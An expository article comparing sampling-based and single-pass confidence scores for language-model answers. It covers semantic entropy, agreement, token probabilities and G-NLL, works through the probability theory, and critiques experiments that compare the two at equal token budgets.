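# Sampling-based uncertainty in language models: extra compute or a different measurement?

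## What sampled and single-pass confidence scores measure

A confidence score is a number attached to a language model's answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a model run at scale produces far more answers than people can check. With a usable score, an operator can accept high-scoring answers and send the rest to a search engine, a second model or a human reviewer.

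An operator can get a confidence score in two broad ways. One is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. The other is to use a single answer, either by asking the model how sure it is or by looking up the probabilities it assigned to the text it produced. Repeated sampling has often been better at picking out errors, but it also takes several times as much computing. Its advantage might come only from the extra computing, or repeated sampling might measure something about the model that a single answer leaves out. Which explanation is right matters a good deal to anyone who wants to monitor a model without using much computing.

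### From token probabilities to an answer distribution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is picked about one time in five.

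A setting called temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Ten samples from the same model will therefore agree more at a low temperature than at a high one.

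The probability of a complete text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. But many texts give the same answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording, and a model that reasons before it answers can reach one result by many routes. Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to each answer gives the answer distribution:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(text | prompt), summed over every wording and reasoning path that ends in that answer.

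Nobody can compute this sum exactly because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling K complete answers and tallying them.

### Scores from several samples

The simplest sampled score is agreement, also known as self-consistency, which is the share of the K answers that match the most common one. It began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 reasoning paths per problem and kept only the most frequent final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They also noted that the share of samples behind the most frequent answer tracked accuracy closely, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

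Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and six answers name one city, three name a second and one names a third. Agreement is 0.6. (Some papers instead compute the share of samples that match the particular answer the user will see. If greedy decoding happened to return the second city, that version would give 0.3.)

Counting is easy when answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, someone has to decide which answers are the same, and semantic entropy is a procedure for doing that. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to more models and to longer texts. It has three steps:

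1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. Each new answer joins the first group it matches or else starts a group of its own.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

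In the "discrete" version, p is just the share of samples in the group. The full version weights each sample by the probability the model gave it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, the discrete version gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0 and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. A higher entropy means a lower confidence.

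Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread out. Ten answers in groups of 6 and 4 have an entropy of 0.67, while groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.23. Agreement is 0.6 in both cases.

Grouping answers by meaning can greatly affect the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues describe a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which describes a model with so little doubt much better.

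Grouping can also go wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, they found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about a launch date where the procedure separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so raised a false alarm. Grouping is all or nothing, and Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their method replaces the groups with degrees of similarity.

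These scores can detect only arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. If it named the wrong one every time, agreement would be 1 and entropy 0, so the scores would not detect the error.

### Scores from a single answer

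Verbalized confidence is a probability of being correct that the model states in words or digits. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, introduced it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions. The target for each question was the model's success rate on questions of that type. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, prompted models, including GPT-4, for a number without fine-tuning them. Most numbers fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and the models were right much less often than that.

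It is unclear what a model's stated confidence refers to. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, point out that a model may give answer A with 100% confidence on one run and answer B with 95% on the next. No single distribution could assign both probabilities. The model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing in the decoding procedure makes the percentage match the answer distribution.

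(Verbalized confidence need not come from one pass, either. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ask for a number in each of K samples and average it over the samples that gave the majority answer. In the example above that would be the average of six numbers.)

Token-probability confidence, or logit confidence, comes from the probabilities the model computed while writing one answer. The simplest version is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its token probabilities. Since every extra token lowers this product, researchers often average the log-probabilities instead of adding them. This correction has had some success in practice, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it has little theoretical basis.

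A text's probability also differs from the probability of the answer it contains. In the Paris example, greedy decoding might return "Paris" with probability 0.5, while Paris has probability 0.9 in the answer distribution. A text's probability can be misleadingly high, too. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false claim in which every word is likely after the words before it.

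A newer version, from Gabriel and Wang's *The First Token Knows* (2026), uses only the position of the first content-carrying token in the answer. It computes the entropy H of the 100 most probable tokens at that position and defines confidence as 1 − H / ln 100. Confidence is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly across the hundred. Suppose the three cities in the example begin with different tokens, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then H is 0.90 nats, the same as the semantic entropy of the ten samples, and confidence is about 0.8. One pass gives the quantity that the ten samples estimated, but only because the first token determines the answer in this example.

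### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

One distribution has now produced an agreement of 0.6, an entropy of 0.90 and a first-token confidence of 0.8. Researchers usually compare such scores using AUROC, which does not depend on their scales. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

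A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are correct, so 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers commonly report the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

Five invented answers, three of them correct, show how far the two can come apart:

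| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Average confidence** | 60% correct | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Score A ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is perfect, but it is badly overconfident. Score B is calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Score C orders five of the six correct-wrong pairs properly, but ranks answer 3, which is correct, below answer 4, which is wrong.

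Real scores can also have a better AUROC but a worse calibration error. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model on GSM8K. The probability of the answer text had an AUROC of 0.838 and a calibration error of 0.104. A hybrid of text probability and sample agreement had a worse AUROC (0.786) but a better calibration error (0.081).

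An operator with some labelled data can rescale Score A into sensible probabilities, but this leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't fix a bad order. This is one reason to compare methods by AUROC. Another, according to Del and colleagues, is that stated confidences are often on the wrong scale and agreement is coarse when K is small, since with two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1.

### Two explanations for the advantage of sampling

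In the same experiments, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that the text probability of one answer had a higher AUROC than the consistency of five samples, at 0.836 versus 0.758 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and 0.841 versus 0.793 on TriviaQA, a trivia test. So five answers don't always beat one. Consistency did beat a single verbalized confidence, which reached only 0.573 on SQuAD and 0.700 on TriviaQA, and gaps like that gave sampling its reputation.

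On the compute explanation, sampling does better because it uses more compute when answering. Podolak and Verma say that semantic entropy looks superior because of its larger compute budget, not because of the grouping or the entropy. In earlier work on accuracy, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate prompting strategies, such as having several copies of a model debate, with plain majority voting over samples. Much of the apparent gain from the elaborate strategies disappeared once majority voting had the same budget.

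The access explanation holds that sampling does better because it reveals the answer distribution. A single answer looks the same whether the model would give it nine times in ten or three times in ten. On this view, the extra tokens help only by showing the alternatives. Gabriel and Wang go further for short factual questions, regarding sampling as a compute-intensive way to estimate uncertainty that is already largely visible in the first token's probabilities.

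The two explanations lead to different expectations in three kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | If only compute matters | If only access matters |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods generate the same number of tokens | The gap closes | The gap remains, unless the single pass also brings out the alternatives |
| Both scores come from the same samples | The scores do equally well | The score that uses the spread of answers does better |
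| A score reads the distribution from one pass | It does worse than sampling, having spent less | It does about as well as sampling |

None of these is decisive alone. When token counts are equalised, a long reasoning trace can itself run through several candidate answers, which gives the single pass access to alternatives as well as more compute. Podolak and Verma think this is how the extra tokens help, so their position is less purely about compute than it first sounds. Reading two scores from the same samples holds compute fixed, so any difference between the scores must come from the information they use. A tie would be harder to interpret, because the stated confidences might carry the same information as the spread. A one-pass score could also fail simply because it measures the distribution poorly, as text probability does when the model has many ways to word one answer.

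Both explanations may be partly true. More reasoning can change the answer distribution itself by making the right answer more probable, and agreement between samples can then be a good measure of the changed distribution. Ordinary sampling also combines the two, since each further sample uses more compute and adds another draw from the distribution.

### What a matched budget can match

In a matched-budget comparison, both methods spend the same amount of a chosen resource, and the choice of resource can determine the result. Wang and colleagues, in their work on token economies, distinguish the number of queries, the number of tokens and the monetary cost. They calculate the cost as c = α₁n_I + α₂n_O, where n_I and n_O are the numbers of input and output tokens and α₁ and α₂ are the respective prices per token. Budgets could also be matched on arithmetic operations or delay.

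When a provider draws several samples from one prompt in parallel, the model reads the prompt once and the samples share that cost. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of 20 tokens, and suppose that an output token costs five times as much as an input token:

| | One short answer | Ten short answers in parallel | One pass of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Generated tokens | 20 | 200 | 200 |
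| Prompt and generated tokens | 1,020 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Cost, in input-token prices | 1,100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Generation steps in sequence | 20 | 20 | 200 |

Drawing ten samples here generates ten times as many tokens as drawing one, costs 1.8 times as much and processes only 1.18 times as many tokens in total. Arithmetic operations increase by roughly the same factor as total tokens, because for a given model they grow about in proportion to the tokens it processes. Ten separate calls that each read the prompt again would process 10,200 tokens.

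The methods in the two right-hand columns use the same number of tokens and cost the same, but their delays differ. With enough hardware, parallel samples take about as long as one short answer, while the long pass needs ten times as many sequential steps.

Sharing the prompt helps much less with reasoning models, because most of the compute goes to generating the output. If each answer includes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, ten samples process about 51,000 tokens against 6,000 for one, or 8.5 times as many. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. For ordinary questions, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that semantic entropy takes five to ten times the compute of one answer.

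Grouping answers by meaning also adds compute. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, each in both directions, and the number grows with the square of the sample count. To reduce this, researchers usually compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this takes between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order in which the answers arrive. Kuhn and colleagues considered the added compute small because their entailment model had 1.5 billion parameters and one comparison took less time than generating a single token with the main model. The amount depends on the comparison model, though. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, and a token count that covers only the model under test would omit these comparisons. Answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters don't need a comparison model,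 since a program can match them exactly.

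## What probability theory says one pass can and cannot reveal

According to the access explanation, extra samples are worth the compute only if one pass doesn't reveal the whole answer distribution. How much one pass reveals depends on the form of the answer.

### One-token answers

Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer a multiple-choice question with only one letter, and the token probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Each answer has only one wording and no reasoning comes before it, so these three probabilities are the answer distribution, and one pass gives them exactly.

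Ten samples would be ten random draws from the same three probabilities. They might split 6, 3 and 1, but could also split 8, 2 and 0. The split depends only on the probabilities and chance, and chance has no bearing on which letter is correct. So no score computed from the draws can detect errors better than the best score computed from the probabilities themselves. Sampling here uses extra compute to get less information than the probabilities already provide.

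(This assumes that the operator can see the token probabilities, which commercial providers don't always release. Some vocabularies also have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front, and the operator then has to add the two probabilities together.)

An answer distribution also depends on the temperature. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a different temperature effectively means choosing a different language model. For one-token answers, software can adjust for a new temperature by rescaling the probabilities from the same pass. When the model reasons first, rescaling isn't enough, because a new temperature also changes which reasoning traces the model writes.

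### Free text

Suppose a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The city is Paris", each with probability 0.3, and names one other city with the remaining 0.1. The answer Paris has a probability of 0.9, but a pass that produces one of these three wordings gives only the probability of that wording, 0.3.

A second model answers "Paris", "Lyon" or "Marseille" with probability 0.3 each and a fourth city with probability 0.1. One pass can again produce a text with probability 0.3. The text probability is then the same for both models, but the entropy over answers is 0.33 nats for the first, which is nearly certain, and 1.31 nats for the second, which is close to guessing.

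A text's probability does set a lower bound on the probability of its answer. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, note that a meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct observed wordings combined. If a single text has a probability of 0.95, its answer has at least 0.95, and further samples can add little. If the text has 0.3, the answer could have anything from 0.3 to 1. A high text probability is therefore good evidence that the answer distribution is concentrated, but a low one is poor evidence that it is spread out. In the Paris example, a sample with the second wording would raise the lower bound to 0.6, and one with the third would raise it to 0.9.

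One pass gives more than the probability of its own text, since the model computes probabilities for the alternatives at every step. But at the first step of the Paris example, these would show a three-way split between "Paris", "It's" and "The", without showing that all three lead to the same city. For this reason, Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence uses the first token that carries content.

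### Answers after reasoning

For a model that reasons before it answers, the sum runs over reasoning traces:

p(answer) = Σ p(trace) × p(answer | trace).

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses this formula to explain why voting over samples works. One completion contains only one trace, so it leaves out the support an answer would get from the other traces the model could have written.

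Take a model with only three possible traces:

| Trace | Probability of the trace | Answer it leads to | Probability of that answer after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.3 | B | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.2 | A | 0.99 |

The probability of A is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.693, plus at most 0.003 from trace 2, so about 0.70. An operator who reads the final token's probability in one pass will see 0.99 whichever trace the pass follows. Three times in ten it will follow trace 2, and the 0.99 will be for B, which has a probability of only about 0.30. The operator therefore can't use this number to tell the majority answer from the minority one.

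One pass also gives the probability of the trace it followed. That would be useful if there were only three possible traces, but real traces are long. A trace of 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. It is that small mostly because the same reasoning can be phrased in so many ways, and the other terms in the sum remain unknown.

Both 0.70 and 0.99 are correct probabilities, but they apply at different moments. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the probabilities change by stopping a trace at several points and sampling many continuations from each. In one example, 12 is the most probable answer early on, and 18 overtakes it later. The paper also proves that the entropy at each point doesn't determine which answer is most probable. A split of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B has the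 same entropy as the reverse, so semantic entropy alone can't show whether a user has received the majority answer.

Telling the model to skip the reasoning and answer in one token can't replace the sum over reasoning traces, because it gives a different distribution. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) separates the probability of an answer without thinking from the probability summed over thinking traces. A model that can't solve a problem without reasoning may spread its probability evenly over four letters when it answers immediately, and still get the right answer nearly every time when it reasons.

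Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how reasoning affects both kinds of score. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and ran Qwen3-VL-8B on the same tests with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Their main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. It is 0 when the discarding order is random and 1 when it is perfect.

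| Test | Direct answer: probability of one | Direct answer: agreement of ten | After reasoning: probability of one | After reasoning: agreement of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 0.710 | 0.525 | 0.231 | 0.264 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525 | 0.436 | 0.241 | 0.478 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) | 0.450 | 0.107 | 0.123 | 0.434 |
| Maths (MathVista) | 0.432 | 0.345 | 0.219 | 0.684 |

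One answer's probability did better on all four tests when the model answered directly, and agreement did better on all four when it reasoned first. The compute explanation has trouble with the direct answers, where ten samples did worse than one. The access explanation predicts roughly this reversal. (Agreement doesn't always hold up under reasoning, though. On pet breeds it fell by half.)

Welch and colleagues argue that a trace usually determines the answer before the model formally gives it, which makes the final tokens easy to predict whether or not they are right. To test this, they masked every mention of the final answer in OK-VQA traces that contained it, then recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 they got without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

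More samples don't help much if the score still uses only the last factor of the formula. Welch and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. On MathVista, averaging the log-probabilities of ten final answers gave a ratio of 0.036, while measuring agreement among ten answers gave 0.767. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, however, averaging did better, at 0.556 against 0.455, so final-token probabilities can still carry useful information after reasoning.

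The prompt, the model's parameters and the decoding settings completely determine a reasoning model's answer distribution, so a model could in principle estimate that distribution in one pass and report the estimate. The formula shows only that the probability of the final token is not that estimate.

### The scoring-rule argument for a single sequence

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) argues that one sequence is enough for a principled measure of uncertainty. It starts from scoring rules, which penalize a predicted distribution once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if predicting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty.

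To turn a scoring rule into a measure of uncertainty, they draw outcomes from the model's own distribution and take the average penalty. A model that spreads its probability widely gets a high average penalty, even though its prediction matches the source of the outcomes exactly. (The full derivation has a second term, for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing it would require averaging over all the other parameters the model might have had, so they drop it, as most work in this area does.)

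The logarithmic score sets the penalty for outcome y at −ln p(y). Its average is

−Σ p(y) ln p(y),

which is the entropy. Every possible sequence contributes to this sum, so estimating it takes many samples.

The zero-one score sets the penalty at 0 if the outcome is the most likely sequence, y*, and at 1 otherwise. The average penalty is just the chance of getting some other sequence:

1 − p(y*).

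Only one sequence matters now. Since ranking answers by this quantity is the same as ranking them by −ln p(y*), Aichberger and colleagues use the latter. Finding y* exactly would mean searching an exponentially large set, so they approximate it with greedy decoding. They call the result G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

G-NLL = −Σ ln (probability of the most probable token at each step).

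Greedy decoding can miss the most likely sequence. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after X and 0.95 after Y. Greedy decoding picks X, so its sequence has a probability of at most 0.30, while the best sequence starting with Y has a probability of 0.38. Aichberger and colleagues ran simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and sequences of length four, which let them compute the true maximum, and found that greedy decoding usually came close to it.

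They also derive how many samples are enough for each quantity. Let P be the total probability of all sequences whose log-probability is within ε of the maximum. Drawing ln(1/δ) / P samples from the model will produce at least one of these sequences with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate the entropy of texts to within ε with the same probability, (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / 2ε² samples are enough, where a and b are the lowest and highest log-probabilities a sequence can have. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and a range of 10 nats, the formulas give 10 samples for the maximum and 738 for the entropy. Fewer may be enough in practice, so these numbers don't show that entropy needs 70 times as many samples.

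The derivation proves that the probability of the most likely text is a legitimate measure of uncertainty, with the same kind of justification as entropy. It does not prove that the two measure the same thing or that either is better at detecting errors. The choice of scoring rule determines what is measured, and experiments have to settle which measure is more useful. G-NLL did well against ten-sample methods in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, but Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that rankings of such methods change with the procedure for marking answers correct.

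There is also a second choice, between a distribution over texts and a distribution over answers:

| | Over texts | Over answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Logarithmic score** | Entropy of texts: many samples | Semantic entropy: many samples |
| **Zero-one score** | Probability of the most likely text: one greedy pass | Probability of the most likely answer: many samples |

Three of the four combinations need many samples. In an appendix, Aichberger and colleagues apply the zero-one score to groups of texts with the same meaning. One text is then no longer enough, because it doesn't give the probability of its group. They leave open whether an efficient approximation exists.

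Agreement is the usual sampling estimate of the probability of the most likely answer. So agreement and G-NLL come from the same scoring rule, but agreement applies it to answers and G-NLL to complete texts. For the model with three wordings of "Paris", the zero-one uncertainty is 0.7 over texts and 0.1 over answers. The two values would be equal if every answer had a single wording, as with one-token answers. They are very far apart for long reasoning traces, because even the most likely complete text has a tiny probability.

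### How far off a small sample can be

Sampling can approximate the answer distribution in all these settings. With K samples, agreement moves in steps of 1/K, so ten samples can't distinguish an agreement of 0.72 from 0.78.

Random sampling adds a larger error. If an answer has probability p, its share of K samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. For p = 0.7 and K = 10, the standard deviation is 0.14, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. An answer with probability 0.8 appears in all ten samples with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, and one with probability 0.9 does so more than a third of the time.

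Agreement is also too high on average when several answers have similar probabilities. If two answers have a probability of 0.5 each, one of them must get at least five of the ten samples and usually gets more, so the average agreement is 0.62 rather than 0.5. Testing more prompts doesn't remove this bias. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) considers prompts with two possible answers and estimates how often a sample differs from the more probable one. With m prompts and K samples for each, finite sampling adds an expected squared error of at most 1/(2πK) + 1/(4mK), and only the second term shrinks as prompts are added.

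Estimated entropy also errs towards too much confidence, because a small sample tends to miss rare answers. The average shortfall is roughly (m − 1)/2K, where m is now the number of possible answers. This is a general result about entropy, and *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) uses it to correct estimates for animal signals. For three possible answers and ten samples, the shortfall is 0.1 nats, so a true entropy of 0.90 would be measured at about 0.80 on average. With 11 possible answers, it would be 0.5. The approximation becomes inaccurate when there are very many possible answers, but the estimate from ten samples still can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30.

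This shortfall is larger for prompts with more possible answers, which are often the more uncertain ones, so it narrows the gaps between the scores that an operator most wants to tell apart. A shortfall of the same size for every prompt would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged.

### Getting more from the same samples

Subtracting the shortfall would be easy if anyone knew m. For free text nobody does, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a way of estimating it from ecology, where researchers have long had to guess how many species a survey missed. The "semantic alphabet size" is the number of different meanings a model could produce for a prompt. Meanings that appear only once in the sample are a sign that there are others still unseen. If k meanings appear in K samples and f of them appear exactly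 once, the Good-Turing estimate of the total is

kK / (K − f).

Ten answers in groups of 6 and 4 give an estimate of 2 meanings, so nothing seems to be missing. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 give 3.3, and groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 8.3. The formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, because it then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which uses the entailment probabilities between answers so that two answers can partly share a meaning.

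An older correction, from Chao and Shen, applies the same idea to the entropy estimate. It multiplies each group's share by the estimated coverage, 1 − f/K, to leave room for unseen meanings, then gives rare groups extra weight to make up for similar groups the sample missed. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to 1.06.

McCabe and colleagues tested these estimators with five models on four question sets, comparing ten-sample estimates with the semantic entropy of 100 samples. The ordinary estimate was too low on average, as the theory predicts. Their combined method had the smallest squared error for every model and question set. With Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, for instance, it cut the error from 1.79 to 0.69, while the Chao-Shen correction alone reached 1.10. (The 100-sample reference is itself only an estimate, and grouping mistakes can push the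 entropy up instead of down.)

Estimates of the number of meanings detected wrong answers better than any of the semantic entropy estimates did. More accurate entropy estimates improved on the ordinary version but still did worse than counting meanings, which is some evidence against treating entropy as the right target.

Ciosek and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. They start with a belief, learned from 200 other prompts, about how many meanings a prompt is likely to have, and another about how the probability is spread among those meanings. Each new sample updates the counts, and the probability of its text sets a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. The method keeps sampling until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough, so harder prompts get more samples.

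On average, the Bayesian estimate needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to reach the same AUROC. Its advantage was largest with the fewest samples. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples per prompt, against 0.670 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the figures were 0.763 and 0.734. It was often competitive even with one sample, when it was based only on a text probability and a prior.

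In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) combine counts and probabilities for a different purpose, choosing the best answer to a maths problem. They add up the probabilities of the distinct sampled traces that lead to each answer and discard the least probable traces. On four sets of maths problems, their method needed at most half as many samples as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. In theory, the method's estimation error can shrink exponentially with the number of samples, K, instead of in proportion to 1/K, but this advantage fades when the probabilities are very small, as they are for long traces.

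These methods weaken the case for always drawing ten samples. Part of the compute used for sampling is needed only because crude estimators discard the text probabilities or don't account for what the sample missed.

### What unlimited samples would give

Zhou and colleagues also split the expected squared error of an answer's share of the samples into two parts:

p(1 − p)/K + (p − c)²,

where p is the probability the model gives the answer, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. More samples shrink the first part. The second part doesn't contain K at all.

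Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95. With ten samples, the first part is 0.005 and the second is 0.90. A thousand samples would make the first part negligible and leave the second unchanged. They would show precisely how strongly the model favours this answer, but the answer would still be wrong. Self-consistent errors are the extreme case, with p close to 1. Unlimited sampling recovers the model's distribution over answers, but whether that distribution favours the truth depends on the model.

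## Experiments that equalise the number of generated tokens

Ten samples can show more of a model's answer distribution than one pass, but we can't tell from theory how much this helps when both methods generate the same amount of text. Podolak and Verma tested this most directly, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, on 270 questions from five datasets. For the sampled score, they had the model give ten short answers to each question without reasoning, then computed the semantic entropy of those answers. For the single-pass score, they forced the model to write a reasoning trace of a set length, then give one answer and state its confidence.

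### One long trace against ten short answers

Without a reasoning trace, the answer and the stated confidence took about 15 tokens together, and the confidence was barely better than chance at picking out errors. A trace that brought the total to 223 tokens, about as many as the ten short answers used, improved it a great deal:

| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, after reasoning | Semantic entropy, ten short answers | Share of the gap closed |
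|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (AUROC) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Fact retrieval (AUROC) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Mathematics (AUROC) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 52% |
| *Average tokens, all questions* | *15* | *223* | *218* | |

The last column divides the improvement from reasoning by the original gap. For all questions, this is (0.72 − 0.56) / (0.88 − 0.56), or 0.16 / 0.32.

Equalising token counts therefore removed about half of sampling's advantage, whereas the compute explanation predicts that all of it would disappear. Under the access explanation, extra tokens can help by bringing out alternative answers. This fits fairly well with the finding that reasoning helped most on fact-retrieval questions, even though models can normally answer them without reasoning. A likely reason is that 200 tokens are enough to mention several candidate names or dates, but often too few to finish one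 solution to a maths problem, let alone compare several.

Longer traces continued to help in mathematics. At about 3,500 tokens, stated confidence nearly caught up with semantic entropy. That is some 16 times as many tokens as the ten short answers used, so a single pass can match sampling here, but it is by far the more expensive way to get the same AUROC. (The long trace also produces better answers, which ten short guesses don't.)

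Podolak and Verma conclude that a model's stated confidence is trustworthy only after the model has explored its possible answers, and they attribute semantic entropy's success to its larger token budget. Their results show that a stated confidence after 15 tokens is a poor guide to what one pass can achieve, but not that compute is decisive, because half the gap remained at equal token counts and the two methods differed in more than how they used their tokens.

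### What else differed between the two methods

The most important difference is that the two scores were evaluated on different answers. The answers after reasoning were right 55% of the time and the short answers 37%. Both sets covered the same 270 questions, so reasoning must have corrected the answers to at least 18% of them, or nearly 50. Semantic entropy was credited for flagging wrong guesses that a little reasoning would have corrected, while stated confidence was tested on how well it ranked the answers given after reasoning. The errors that remain after reasoning may well be harder to detect. An operator whose product uses reasoning also needs a score for the reasoned answer, but the entropy was computed from ten guesses made without reasoning, which the product's users would never see.

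No part of the experiment sampled answers with reasoning. Ten traces of 350 tokens would use the same 3,500 tokens as the longest traces, and they would reveal how far reasoned answers vary. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 3,500 tokens do more good in one trace or spread over ten. (Del and colleagues did sample several reasoned answers per question, but to compare two scores read from the same samples.)

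The temperatures differed too, and temperature changes the answer distribution. The model was also prompted to reason about its confidence, so the extra tokens were not just extra compute. A fairer test of the compute explanation would add a condition in which the model solves the problem in a trace of the same length, without weighing up alternatives.

The token count also favours sampling slightly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grouped the ten answers by meaning, but the reported 218 tokens come to about 22 per answer, too few to include the grouping calls. Each call generates only a few tokens but takes the question and two answers as input. If that input is 100 tokens, the 12 to 22 comparisons needed for groups of 6, 3 and 1 add 1,200 to 2,200 input tokens. The grouping calls hardly change a budget that counts only generated tokens, but they matter for one that counts all tokens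 processed.

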